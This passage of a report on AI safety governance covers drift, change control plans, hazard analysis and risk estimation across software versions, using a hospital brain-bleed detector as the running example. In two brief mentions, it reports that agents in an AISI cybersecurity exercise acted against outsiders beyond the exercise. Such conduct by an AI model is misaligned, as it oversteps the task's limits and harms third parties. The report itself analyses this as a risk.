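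Covariate drift: P_old(X) ≠ P_new(X)

Target drift: P_old(y) ≠ P_new(y)

Concept drift: P_old(y | X) ≠ P_new(y | X)

Covariate drift is a change in the inputs. If the hospital buys a scanner that produces grainier images, the software receives images unlike those it was trained on and may miss more bleeds. Rotalinti and colleagues describe a case in breast cancer screening where a software update to the mammography equipment subtly altered the images. The share of women recalled for further tests tripled, although the AI model had not changed. The remedy was to reset the model's decision threshold for the new equipment software.

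Target drift is a change in how common each answer is. Suppose the hospital becomes the regional trauma centre, so that its 10,000 scans a year include 400 bleeds instead of 200. If the software still misses 5 per cent of bleeds, it will miss 20 a year instead of 10, even though it is no worse at reading scans.

Concept drift is a change in the correct answer for the same input. If a guideline introduced in April classes very small bleeds as urgent, leaving a scan with such a bleed in the ordinary queue would be correct in March but an error in April, even if the image and the software's score were identical. An investigator has to know which guideline was in force to decide whether the software made an error.

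These types of drift often occur together. In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, because the pandemic had changed the hospital's mix of patients and the model was raising false alarms. A different mix of patients changes the inputs, and a new disease can also change what a given set of readings means. Rotalinti and colleagues caution that a fall in performance is not enough to identify which type of drift caused it. They also class a manufacturer's change to the decision threshold as concept drift, but in an incident record it fits better under updates, because someone chose to make the change and can say when.

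### New permissions and new habits

A system's behaviour depends on more than its model. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) points out that a manufacturer may revise a language model's standing instructions, or the collection of documents the model consults, without visibly changing the surrounding application's code. A test of that code could pass before and after the revision.

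Permissions can matter even more. The agents in AISI's cybersecurity exercise had internet access. Without it, they would have been just as inclined to misbehave but much less able to hurt anyone outside. The hospital's software can now only move a scan up or down a list. If the hospital allowed it to mark scans as read, the same missed bleed could mean that no radiologist ever looked at the scan.

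Staff habits and skills change as well. IMDRF lists over-reliance on the software, fatigue from checking its outputs and loss of clinical knowledge among the risks, and notes that they may develop too slowly for testing or early use to reveal them. When the hospital first bought its software, radiologists might have glanced through the ordinary queue for anything alarming. A year later they might trust the ranking and stop, so each bleed the software missed would wait longer. The software's miss rate would not show this delay, because it would still be missing the same number of bleeds. Staff can also start to dismiss the software after too many false alarms. IMDRF suggests investigating when clinicians often override a device that appears to be working as expected.

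A system can also change the data it will later receive. Rotalinti and colleagues use sepsis prediction as an example. If warnings lead doctors to treat patients earlier, the patients' condition changes, and so do the tests doctors order and the relation between early readings and the eventual diagnosis. An investigator looking only at the data would see the drift but not its cause, which is the doctors' response to the model.

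### When the law sees a new system

Once the EU's postponed rules for high-risk AI apply, a system that undergoes a "substantial modification" will need a new conformity assessment to check that it meets the AI Act's requirements. Article 3(23) defines this as a change after release that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Approving the hospital's software for a new purpose, such as finding tumours, would qualify. An unplanned retraining would qualify only if it affected compliance.

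Article 43(4) exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) notes that the threshold for substantial modification is still unclear, although EU bodies have started to issue guidance.

In the United States, a change to most devices requires a new submission to the FDA if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or if it is a major change in intended use. In 2022, the maker of Rapid ICH, a tool that flags suspected brain bleeds, filed again for what it called a minor change. According to the device summary, as reproduced by the consultancy Innolitics, the only difference was additional data for training and validation. The FDA received the submission on 19 May and cleared it on 12 September, 116 days later.

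A predetermined change control plan lets a manufacturer make planned changes to a device without applying to the FDA again and waiting for its review. The manufacturer describes the changes, tests and limits in the plan, which the FDA reviews together with the device. The agency explained the procedure in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) and replaced that version in August 2025.

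IMDRF's draft of 7 April 2026 leaves each country to decide when a changed device counts as new. It distinguishes two kinds of local change. A hospital's copy may be customised, by choosing among settings the manufacturer has already validated, or localised, by retraining the model on the hospital's own data. IMDRF says a change control plan could cover both where national law allows. It also recommends version control for these copies, so that a manufacturer can trace a failure and return to an earlier version if necessary.

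### One change control plan, step by step

On 12 June 2026, the FDA (2026) cleared Brainomix 360 Hyperdensity together with a change control plan. The software outlines unusually bright areas on head scans, which can be fresh blood, and measures their volume. A physician reviews the result alongside the original images.

The plan permits two changes. Brainomix may retrain the model on a larger dataset with more examples of particular types of bleed, or adjust the probability at which the software marks an area as a given type. The plan does not allow new medical uses, changes to the physician's workflow, or continuous learning in the field.

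After either change, Brainomix has to repeat the kind of testing it used for the original device, checking how closely the software's outlines match the reference and how precise the volumes are. It also has to guard against the risks named in the plan, including unintended bias and overfitting, where a model learns peculiarities of its training data that do not hold for other patients.

The limit is that the change must not cause "unacceptable degradation" in either measure. The public summary gives no figures for this, but the study of the original device shows what they might look like. There, the average error in volume had to be below 7.5 millilitres, even at the upper end of its 95 per cent confidence interval. The Dice score, which measures how far two outlines overlap, had to be above 70 per cent at the lower end of its interval:

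Dice = 2 × shared volume / (software's volume + radiologists' volume)

If the software and the radiologists each outline 10 millilitres and agree on 7 of them, the score is 14 / 20, or 70 per cent.

Under the FDA's 2024 guidance, if the new version fails testing, the manufacturer should record the failure and not make the change. It may test again only if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan. Releasing a change that departs from the plan usually requires a new submission, and a company that skips a required submission is selling what the law calls an adulterated and misbranded device. If the new version passes, Brainomix locks the model, announces the change in release notes and installs the update without the hospital having to act.

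Small losses can add up if each update is compared only with the previous version. Suppose each update to the hospital's software is allowed to lower its sensitivity, the share of bleeds it detects, by up to two percentage points. Five updates could then take sensitivity from 95 to 85 per cent, tripling the number of missed bleeds, even though every update passed its test. The FDA guidance therefore recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the latest version.

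Afdideh and colleagues simulated a similar process using records of 20,336 patients from a public sepsis dataset. They reserved 4,067 as a fixed test set and put a prediction model through 11 rounds of retraining and review. Eight candidate versions passed outright, one passed on condition of closer monitoring, and one went to clinicians for review. The procedure rejected the last because it detected only 42.8 per cent of sepsis cases in the test, below the minimum of 65 per cent. The thresholds were illustrative, and no patient's treatment depended on the result.

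Their system also evaluated the released model separately from the candidate update. In the final round, it rejected the candidate and raised an alarm about the released model, so neither was fit for use. A rule that only blocks bad updates would have left the failing model running.

### Changes that nobody submits

These approval rules all apply when someone changes the system. In the mammography case, the AI's manufacturer had not changed it, so it had nothing to submit. Resetting the decision threshold to correct the fault, however, would have been a change to the AI and could have needed approval under the American rule.

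Manufacturers must still monitor their devices after release, and the FDA guidance allows a change control plan to name observed drift as a trigger for retraining. But IMDRF acknowledges that manufacturers may depend on hospitals for much of the data, so a manufacturer could remain unaware of a new scanner until someone complains. Reporting rules do not ensure that such problems are detected. Afdideh and colleagues observe that the FDA's database of adverse events cannot capture a gradual decline that never amounts to a reportable event.

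A similar gap arises when a manufacturer builds a device around another company's hosted model. IMDRF lists changes in such models among the risks. If the model's developer alters it without notice, the rules may well cover the resulting change to the device, but the manufacturer does not know it has anything to submit.

### What an incident record must state about the version

A device can remain legally the same while its model changes repeatedly. If the Brainomix software were retrained three times under its plan, it would still be the device that the FDA cleared in June 2026. A register that recorded only the device's name would combine incidents from four versions. The FDA's guidance suggests a more detailed record, since the agency requires a new device identifier for a new version of any device that carries one, and asks manufacturers how they will track adverse events for different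 updates.

For an investigator, the version is the whole system as it stood at the time of the event, including its settings, tools and permissions. The measurements of hosted models show that a name is not enough to identify the version. The record should also include the date and "behavioral anchors", as *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* advises. These anchors are the system's answers to a fixed set of questions at about that time. If the answers later change, the investigator at least knows that the system now available may not be the one that failed.

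The five routes of change suggest the rest of the record:

- the model's exact identifier, the date and time of the event, and the most recent update
- for a system that learns in use, a saved copy or a log of what it had learned
- the decision threshold and other settings, the standing instructions, and any documents the model could consult
- the tools and permissions available to the system
- the equipment that supplied the input, with its own software version
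- the guideline or definition that made the output an error
- what the staff were supposed to do with the output, and what they did

The last three items describe the surroundings rather than the version, but an investigator needs them to tell an update from drift or a change of habit. For the patient with the weak arm, the record might show that release 4.1 scored the scan 0.31 at 02:14 on 3 March, when the threshold for an urgent reading was 0.50. It would also show that the image came from a scanner installed in February, and that no radiologist had looked through the ordinary queue that night. If release 4.1 had ranked similar bleeds correctly until February, the investigator would check the scanner first.

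The hospital won't be able to fill in some entries, especially when another company hosts the model. It should write "unknown" for these, not the version running on the day someone completes the form. IMDRF recommends that devices automatically log their inputs, outputs, model version and context, which would spare the hospital from reconstructing them months later.

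## What change does to hazards and risk estimates

A change to a system can make one part of its safety analysis outdated and leave the rest valid. After an update, a hazard's description may still be accurate even though its list of causes is incomplete and its probability estimate is wrong. Risk estimates tend to become outdated first because they describe one version operating under one set of conditions.

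### Hazards that survive an update

The hazard "a patient with a bleed waits more than an hour for a reading" still applies after the model, the scanner or the staff's habits change, because its wording refers to none of them. In the *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas recommend this kind of wording, general enough to cover technical failures, design errors, flawed requirements and human procedures. The analyst inverts the hazard to get a safety constraint, in this case that a patient with a bleed must have a reading within an hour. Further constraints cover what should happen if the hazard arises anyway. For example, the hospital might require an alarm for every scan left unread for an hour. It can check both constraints after an update without knowing what the supplier changed.

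The list of causes goes out of date much sooner than the list of hazards. Before the hospital bought its new scanner, nobody had reason to list "the software misreads grainy images" as a cause. If the hospital lets the software mark scans as read, the alarm for unread scans will not sound when the software misses a bleed and marks the scan as read. The hazard is the same, but a safeguard against it has stopped working. *Engineering a Safer World* therefore has analysts consider how controls degrade over time.

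New abilities can add hazards that were not on the list. Suppose the supplier adds a feature that drafts drug orders for stroke patients. Drugs that dissolve clots help many of these patients, but they can kill someone who is bleeding inside the skull. "A patient with a bleed receives a clot-dissolving drug" is a new hazard, and it could arise even if every scan were read within minutes. The *STPA Handbook* tells analysts to revise the list as needed, but someone has to notice that the system can now do something new.

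An analyst could avoid most revisions by choosing a broader hazard, such as "a patient receives the wrong care", but that would give the supplier little idea of what to prevent. As a compromise, the handbook suggests keeping no more than about seven to ten general hazards and, for complex systems, dividing them into more specific ones. The specific hazards need revising more often because they refer to particular processes.

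A hazard's meaning can also change while its wording stays the same. If the hospital's hazard refers to "an urgent bleed", it will occur more often as soon as a guideline classifies very small bleeds as urgent.

There is some evidence that Leveson's method works for AI systems. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applied it to software that warns of sepsis in premature babies, a system that sets insulin doses, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. The main steps carried over with a few adaptations, but the types of losses and hazards did not generalise from one system to another. The hazards identified for the sepsis software might therefore still apply after an update, but would be of little use for the image generators. The paper also notes that the sepsis software's place in the system depends on hospital policy. Doctors control how the software is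 used if they may ignore its warnings, but it constrains them if the hospital makes the warnings binding, so a change in policy could change the analysis even if the code stayed the same.

Their study is a demonstration by people who know the method, and it does not measure how many hazards they missed. One of the hazards they list, a model that fails to meet its performance requirements, also looks more like a cause by the handbook's standards. The difficulty comes partly from where the system's boundary is drawn. Developers control the training data and the model's design but do not directly control what the model learns, so a boundary drawn around the model alone includes something nobody fully controls.

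### Operating conditions that nobody can list

Road vehicles are a harder case than the hospital because their surroundings change constantly. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that the car industry's definitions assume too much knowledge of these surroundings. ISO 26262, a safety standard for road vehicles, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour. But a driverless taxi that stops in its lane because its software cannot determine what to do may be working as its designers intended. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents in which driverless taxis interfered with emergency work. Blocking a fire engine is a safety problem even though none of these incidents definitely harmed anyone.

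A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers dangerous behaviour caused by incomplete requirements or technical limits, and allows developers to deal with hazards discovered after release. It is still based on the assumption that developers can find enough of the dangerous scenarios before release to make the vehicle acceptably safe. Koopman and Widen doubt this, because much of the danger may come from a very large number of very rare hazards.

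When hazards are numerous and individually rare, fixing the ones found in testing may barely reduce how often a vehicle meets one. Suppose a vehicle is exposed to 10,000 different hazards and meets each once in 100 million miles on average. It then meets some hazard about every 10,000 miles, so a million-mile test would reveal about 100 of them. If the developer fixed all 100 perfectly, 9,900 would remain, and the vehicle would meet hazards 99 per cent as often as before. A later update might fix another hundred and introduce a few new ones.

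Koopman and Widen therefore remove the "given environment" from the definition of a safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe. Their definition requires developers to manage safety throughout the vehicle's life. It also requires the vehicle to respond acceptably when it leaves its operational design domain, the conditions it was designed for. Human drivers used to handle those situations, for example by pulling over in a snowstorm.

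The proposal requires the vehicle only to reduce the risk when it reaches its limits, not to drive normally everywhere. Safety in every environment would be an impossible standard if taken literally. But the vehicle's response can itself create a hazard, as the stationary taxis did. The hospital would face the same problem if its software stopped ranking images when it detected an unfamiliar scanner. This would be a sensible precaution, but every patient with a bleed would then wait in the ordinary queue.

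Koopman and Widen argue that standards should be explicit instead of relying on a more generous interpretation of the old definitions, because companies have an incentive to choose whichever reading makes compliance cheapest. They would keep hazard analysis, whose techniques they say "remain applicable". Their preference for constraints over a list of known dangers is close to Leveson's approach. Both approaches allow for causes nobody has thought of, but neither gives a way to estimate how often those causes will arise.

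### Systems without a defined use

Unlike a driverless taxi, a general-purpose model has no single purpose. It can write poems, summarise medical records or operate a computer, and its developer may not know which of these a customer wants it for. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, a paper for the security company Trail of Bits, argues that the risk of such models is "intractable" to evaluate without defined operating conditions, because they have too many applications, each with its own risks. She points out that aviation authorities certify a particular design of aircraft and have no procedure for certifying a generic vehicle.

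She proposes borrowing the operational design domain from automated driving. Before assessing the risk, a company would describe the application, the people involved, the parts of the system through which harm could arise, the protected characteristics of those affected (such as age or disability), and the assets at stake. It would then assess each intended use separately. If the hospital used one chatbot both to summarise reports for doctors and to answer patients' questions, it would need two assessments. A doctor may catch a false statement that a patient would believe, so the same error can carry a different risk in each use.

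But people do not always keep to the intended use. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) cites a December 2025 survey in which 32 per cent of American adults said they had used chatbots for health information. Yet by May 2026 the FDA had not approved any chatbot to diagnose or treat a mental health disorder. If a developer excluded therapy from a chatbot's stated operating conditions, people would still confide in it. The exclusion would reduce the risk only if the chatbot could recognise such conversations and respond safely, which is the kind of enforcement Koopman and Widen demand of vehicles.

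Systems can also operate outside their intended conditions. AISI gave its agents a well-defined cybersecurity exercise, and some of them acted against outsiders. An assessment limited to the exercise would have missed the main danger.

Khlaaf could reply that these examples make a written description of the operating conditions more useful, since it shows when a system has gone beyond them. That seems right, but her argument is weaker against estimates for a single hazard. An analyst can estimate how often a chatbot mishandles conversations about suicide without assessing its poems, though that estimate covers only part of the model's risk.

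### A risk figure for one version in one setting

Khlaaf also objects to measuring software safety through random failures, as engineers do for hardware. A mechanical part wears out at a more or less unpredictable time, whereas software fails under conditions that expose a design flaw. She is right that a failure rate does not locate the flaw, but the rate can still describe how often patients encounter it.

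Suppose the hospital's software always gives the same scan the same score. Its miss rate of 5 per cent then has nothing to do with chance inside the software. It is the share of arriving bleeds that belong to a type the software ranks too low. If different patients arrive, the rate changes. Expected harm per case therefore depends on both the version, v, and the conditions of use, c:

Expected harm per case (v, c) = Σ P1(h, v, c) × P2(h, v, c) × S(h)

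The sum runs over all hazards, h. As before, P1 is the probability of the hazardous situation and P2 is the probability that it leads to harm. S is the average severity of that harm, held constant across versions and settings to keep the formula simple. The analyst must assign each injury to only one hazard, or the sum will count some injuries twice.

Summing over hazards matters because an update can reduce one hazard and increase another. At the hospital, false alarms are a second hazard because they delay correctly flagged patients. Suppose the supplier lowers the threshold for an urgent reading, so the software misses fewer bleeds but raises more false alarms. In this example, every injury has a severity of 1, and P2 is lower for false alarms because the delays they cause are shorter than those from missed bleeds.

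| Per 10,000 scans | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Missed bleeds | 10 | 6 |
| Injuries from missed bleeds (P2 = 0.1) | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Flagged bleeds delayed by false alarms | 5 | 30 |
| Injuries from these delays (P2 = 0.02) | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| All injuries | 1.1 | 1.2 |

The supplier could truthfully announce 40 per cent fewer missed bleeds, although patients would be slightly worse off.

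The conditions of use can affect risk as much as the model version does. If the hospital becomes a trauma centre and the share of scans showing a bleed doubles, P1 per scan for missed bleeds also doubles. If the radiologists also stop glancing through the ordinary queue, and delays become twice as likely to cause injury, P2 doubles as well. The risk from missed bleeds is then four times as high with the same model. A supplier that quotes "one injury in 10,000 scans" should therefore name the release, the type of hospital, the equipment and the way staff use the results.

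Even a correct total doesn't show who is hurt. Koopman and Widen imagine a driving system that halves all road deaths but doubles pedestrian deaths. If 100 deaths including 15 pedestrians became 50 deaths including 30 pedestrians, the total would fall, but pedestrians would bear much more of the danger. Koopman and Widen propose a definition of risk that includes patterns of loss and how much the losses matter to the people affected. This definition is fairer, but it makes risk harder to calculate because people will disagree about how to weight the losses.

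### One rate for two versions

Leaving false alarms aside, suppose several hospitals use the software. Version 1 causes 10 injuries in 100,000 scans. The supplier replaces it with version 2, which causes 4 injuries in 20,000 scans.

| | Scans | Injuries | Injuries per 10,000 scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 100,000 | 10 | 1.00 |
| Version 2 | 20,000 | 4 | 2.00 |
| Both together | 120,000 | 14 | 1.17 |

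The observed rate has doubled, but the pooled rate is only 17 per cent above that of version 1 because most of the scans came from the old version. If version 2 goes on injuring 2 patients in 10,000, the pooled rate will rise gradually, reaching about 1.55 in 10,000 after another 100,000 scans. Someone watching the pooled rate might suspect a gradual decline in safety when the injury rate had changed on the day of the update.

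It is less certain that version 2 is worse. With only four injuries, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its injury rate is wide, from about 0.5 to 5.1 per 10,000 scans. Even if the two versions were equally dangerous, there would be about a 19 per cent chance that 4 or more of the 14 injuries fell among version 2's scans. The supplier should investigate the difference without announcing that the risk has doubled. Comparing missed bleeds would settle the question sooner than comparing injuries, because there are about ten times as many of them.

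The difference might also come from the hospitals. Suppose that 2 per cent of the scans under version 1 showed a bleed, and that the supplier installed version 2 first at trauma centres, where the figure was 4 per cent. Version 1 then handled 2,000 bleeds and version 2 handled 800. Both caused one injury for every 200 bleeds, so the doubling disappears when injuries are counted per bleed. Besides separating the versions, the analyst therefore has to compare them under similar conditions or choose a denominator that allows for the difference in conditions.

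### How far an old record supports a new version

Evidence gathered before an update can still be useful afterward, so not every count should restart from zero. Safety standards allow some reliance on past experience, which they call "proven in use". IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, applies the term to a specific configuration of a component whose operating history shows that dangerous design faults are sufficiently unlikely. ISO 26262 has a similar rule for vehicle parts, based on field data, and requires manufacturers to examine changes to the part or its use. Retraining produces a new configuration, so the old model's record does not automatically apply to the retrained model.

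*Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement & Statistical Evidence* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) groups "proven in use" with labels such as "stress-tested" and "globally at least equivalent", which is used in transport. Each label describes an argument that supports a claim about one system in one environment partly with evidence from a related system or environment. Such an argument also needs the premise that the new system is at least as safe as the old one, and the old system's good record is not evidence for that.

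The alternative is to judge version 2 on its own record. If nothing has gone wrong so far, a calculation known as the rule of three gives a rough upper limit for the risk. Let p be the probability of an injury in one scan. If scans are independent, the probability of no injuries in n scans is (1 − p)^n. The upper limit is the value of p at which such a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance of occurring:

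(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p ≈ 3 / n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 20,000 scans without an injury, the 95 per cent upper limit is 3 / 20,000, or 1.5 per 10,000, which is still higher than the 1 per 10,000 observed for version 1. The supplier would need 30,000 scans without an injury to bring the limit down to version 1's rate.

Frequent updates limit how much evidence a hospital can gather about each version. If the supplier releases a new version every three months, a hospital that does 10,000 scans a year will do only 2,500 with each one. Even if no one is injured in those scans, the upper limit on the risk is 12 injuries per 10,000 scans. Ten similar hospitals could lower the limit to 1.2 by pooling their scans, provided they all run the same version. One hospital would need 300 years of scans without an injury to reach a limit of one in a million.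 *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that, according to IEC 61508, statistical testing can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

The rule also assumes that the scans are independent, which is doubtful if the hospital scans the same patient several times or if one faulty scanner affects a whole week's images. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) derives cautious limits that allow for doubts about independence. The method is Bayesian, meaning it starts with the assessor's beliefs and revises them as evidence arrives.

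A Bayesian assessor might combine the two records by using what is known about version 1 as the starting belief about version 2. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, found that this can make the new system look safer than the evidence warrants, even when version 2 is sure to be at least as good and the method therefore looks cautious.

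In an invented example, an assessor thinks the old software is equally likely to be faultless or to fail, on average, once in 100 uses. The new software then runs 1,000 times without failing. Software that failed once in 100 uses would have only a 0.004 per cent chance of such a run. If the assessor starts from the same even odds for the new software, it looks almost certainly faultless, with an expected failure rate of about 4 in 10 million uses.

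Now suppose the developer had improved the faulty version so that it fails only once in 1,000 uses. It would have a 37 per cent chance of passing the same test. After a pass, the assessor should still give the fault a 27 per cent probability, so the expected failure rate is about 2.7 in 10,000. This is roughly 600 times the first estimate, even though the software was assumed to be better, because the test is less likely to reveal the fault.

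Littlewood and colleagues still see value in old records. They offer a way to combine the old system's record with the assessor's confidence in the improvement while guaranteeing a cautious result. The assessor still needs evidence for that confidence. The hospital could run version 2 on stored scans from when version 1 was in use and compare the bleeds each version missed. This would give fairly direct evidence about P1 under the old conditions, but little about P2, because nobody would be waiting for treatment.

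### Incident counts without a count of use

These calculations need a count of exposure. A hospital can count its scans, but for most AI systems, nobody outside the company knows how many people use them or for what. Mengesha and colleagues explain that a raw count of incidents therefore combines how willing people are to report, how much the system is used, and how often use causes harm. A chatbot with ten times as many users as last year could have more incidents even if each conversation is much safer.

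Choosing what to measure incidents against is also difficult. Of the 74 incidents San Francisco's fire department reported, 11 occurred near the Tenderloin, a small, poor district that Koopman and Widen say is one of the busiest places in the country for emergency calls. The number of incidents there is high per square mile but may be ordinary per emergency call, though residents have more blocked fire engines either way.

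Mengesha and colleagues propose a method for comparing two periods with whatever public data exist. The analyst first writes a precise question that names the subjects, the opportunity for harm, the event to count and the period. The hospital's might be "Among patients with a bleed whose scans the software ranks, how many wait more than an hour each year?" The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately, using direct measurements if possible, combinations of partial sources if not, and expert judgement after that. If the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst should decline to answer. The two trends lead to one of five categories:

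| Category | Harm per exposure | Exposure | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating | Rising | Rising | Urgent attention |
| Mitigating | Falling | Rising | Close monitoring |
| Concentrating | Rising | Falling | Measures for those still at risk |
| Receding | Falling | Falling | Continue the present strategy |
| Unclassifiable | Unclear or flat | Unclear or flat | Better data |

One unclear or flat trend is enough to make a case unclassifiable in their calculations.

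Their main case study concerns Americans who seek support from chatbots about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. It examines how many conversations involved the chatbot encouraging these thoughts or failing to discourage them. The AI Incident Database was little help because its matching entries contained 2 cases in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025, an increase due mostly to two later entries. One covered OpenAI's statement on how many of its users showed signs of suicidal thoughts. The other covered an assessment, across several platforms, of chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote harms such as suicide.

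OpenAI reported that about 0.15 per cent of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues applied this share to estimates of American chatbot use and combined the result with OpenAI's tests of how often its models responded badly.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
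| Conversations with a bad response | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Share with a bad response | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

Harm per exposure fell and exposure rose, so the change was classified as "mitigating", even though the number of bad responses grew by more than 1.5 million. Mengesha and colleagues warn that the category does not indicate the scale of harm. The event they count is closer to a hazardous situation than to harm, so their rate corresponds to P1. The study does not estimate how many of these conversations ended in injury.

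The 2025 figure also pools three versions of ChatGPT's default model. The estimated share of bad responses was 60 per cent until July, 20 per cent in August and September, and 8 per cent from October, so no version had the annual rate of 33 per cent. On the same inputs, American users had about 31,000 conversations with a bad response per week in January 2024 and about 29,000 in December 2025, although the number of users grew sevenfold. The annual totals suggest a growing problem, but by the end of the period the weekly number had returned to near its starting level. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect a rise and fall within a period.

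All of these numbers are rough. OpenAI's tests used deliberately difficult conversations, so they probably overstate how often ordinary ones go wrong. The 0.15 per cent comes from October 2025, and the calculation applies it to both years and to every company's chatbot. Exposure therefore tripled only because the estimated number of users did.

To allow for such errors, the method draws many random values around each estimate and records how often each category results. It gave "mitigating" a weight of 58.6 per cent, "unclassifiable" 31.6 per cent and "escalating" 9.8 per cent. The method moves weight to "unclassifiable" when the direction of a trend is in doubt, so these weights are not plain probabilities. Without that adjustment, the same inputs give about an 82 per cent chance that the rate of bad responses fell. The analysts chose the margins of error themselves, using a factor of 2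 for harm and 1.5 for exposure.

Data on harm are better for driverless vehicles. American companies reported 537 crashes involving injury or property damage in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, while estimated mileage rose from 57 million to 187 million. Crashes fell from 9.4 to about 5.4 per million miles, and "mitigating" received a weight of 91 per cent. However, the 2025 mileage is partly a guess. Mengesha and colleagues scaled up the mileage of the largest operator, Waymo, using the average of two estimates of its market share, 49 and 68 per cent. Either estimate alone would give a rate of 4.4 or 7.5, both below the 2024 rate. The higher share comes from Waymo's proportion of crash reports, so the mileage used to calculate the crash rate is itself partly estimated from crashes. The rate also combines different companies, software versions and roads, so it cannot show whether any particular vehicle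 became safer.

The method works least well when someone causes harm on purpose. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify AI-assisted cyberattacks on large financial firms or investment scams that use faked video and voices. Exposure in these cases would be the number of attempts, which is hard to count because attackers don't disclose them and many failed attempts go unreported.

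## Gradual decline that no single incident shows

Regulators and incident databases collect events one at a time, which makes it hard to notice when a system becomes slightly worse everywhere. Suppose fifty hospitals like the one in the example install an update that raises the bleed-detection software's miss rate from 5 to 6 per cent. The software would then miss 12 bleeds a year at each hospital instead of 10. All 12 would look like the misses the staff already knew about, with a low score, a longer wait and, in most cases, a patient who recovered, so nobody could tell which two were extra. Across the fifty hospitals, the update would delay care for 100 more patients a year and injure about ten of them.

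An investigator who suspects that an update caused the decline can compare the records from before and after it. But if the cause is drift, such as a slow change in the mix of patients, there may be no clear date at which to divide the records.

### What the American device reports contain

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined how well MAUDE, the FDA's main database of device events, covers AI. The study searched the database for reports on devices that the FDA had authorised from 2010 through 2023 and included on its list of AI-enabled devices. It found 943 reports: 857 malfunctions, 84 injuries and 2 deaths.

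Summaries of the study give different numbers of devices. The abstract's "approximately 950" is the number of AI devices the FDA had authorised by August 2024, after the study period. The agency's list for 2010 to 2023 had 882. The dataset contains 823, so this is the number to compare with the 943 reports. All but two of the 882 came through the approval routes that the study covered, so most of the gap between 882 and 823 is unexplained. The reports concern only 20 product types, so most of the 823 devices apparently had no reports.

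Two products, a system that identifies microorganisms and a home blood glucose monitor, account for 594 of the reports, or 63 per cent. Babic and colleagues write that fewer than five devices account for more than 98 per cent, but in their own table the four most reported product types add up to only 82 per cent. They warn against treating the most reported products as the most dangerous. Nobody knows how often people use each device, and manufacturers with many reports may simply report more diligently. A system for monitoring heart rates remotely had only two reports, but both described emergency alerts that never reached the intended recipients.

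The labels are also unreliable. In both death reports, the glucose monitor's manufacturer recorded that the death was unrelated to the device or that nothing suggested a connection. In one of the injury reports, the manufacturer traced the false negative to an analyst's mistake.

Even with better labels, MAUDE would have no way to report drift, because each report describes an individual case. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that estimates a patient's chance of having a disease at 80 per cent. If the patient is healthy, the device has not necessarily malfunctioned, since one in five such patients should be healthy. If it gives the same estimate for 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, something is wrong, but no single patient's report would show it. Doctors who find a device useless may also ignore it without filing a report.

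Missing information makes it even harder to reconstruct a decline from the reports. All 943 lack the event's location, and 32 per cent lack its date, compared with 22 per cent for medical devices generally. Without places and dates, researchers cannot compare hospitals or follow a trend.

Earlier researchers had read the narratives to get more from the database. One analysis, which Babic and colleagues cite, covered 266 reports from 2015 to October 2021. The researchers classified 66 per cent as hazards that could have led to harm, 16 per cent as actual harm and 4 per cent as near misses. They reserved "near miss" for cases in which somebody stepped in to prevent harm, so a missed bleed that did no damage would probably have counted as a hazard. Problems with how people used the devices made up 7 per cent of the events, but 56 per cent of these involved harm, compared with 13 per cent of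 the problems with the devices themselves. In 2024, Handley and colleagues examined whether AI had contributed to the events. Of 429 reports, they judged 108 to be possibly related to AI and found too little information to decide in another 148.

Recalls also suggest that how people use a device matters. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examined 903 devices and found that use-related deviations triggered recalls most often. A database that recorded only what the model did would miss these deviations.

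Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers report every three months if they have significantly updated the training data or if the conditions of use have changed substantially. The same report could cover performance in different groups of patients and whether the device treats similar patients alike, which nobody can judge from one patient. They also suggest labels that state whom the developer tested the device on, to warn hospitals with different patients. They acknowledge a weakness in the quarterly reports, since a manufacturer can report only the changes it knows about.

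Another objection, which Coleman (2025) raises in *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, is that hospitals will not widely adopt monitoring that is too costly or burdensome for their staff. Coleman would limit additional monitoring to devices whose output is unpredictable and could cause meaningful harm, leaving the rest to existing safety procedures. The bleed-detection software would probably qualify, though it may take monitoring to discover that a device is unpredictable.

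### How many cases it takes to see a decline

Injuries are usually too rare to reveal a decline soon enough. Suppose the hospital examines 20,000 scans, of which 400 show a bleed, and the software's miss rate doubles from 5 to 10 per cent. The expected number of missed bleeds would rise from 20 to 40, but the expected number of injuries would rise only from 2 to 4.

Four injuries would be weak evidence of a change. If the expected number is still 2, the probability of 4 or more is

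1 − e^(−2) × (1 + 2 + 2²/2 + 2³/6) ≈ 0.14

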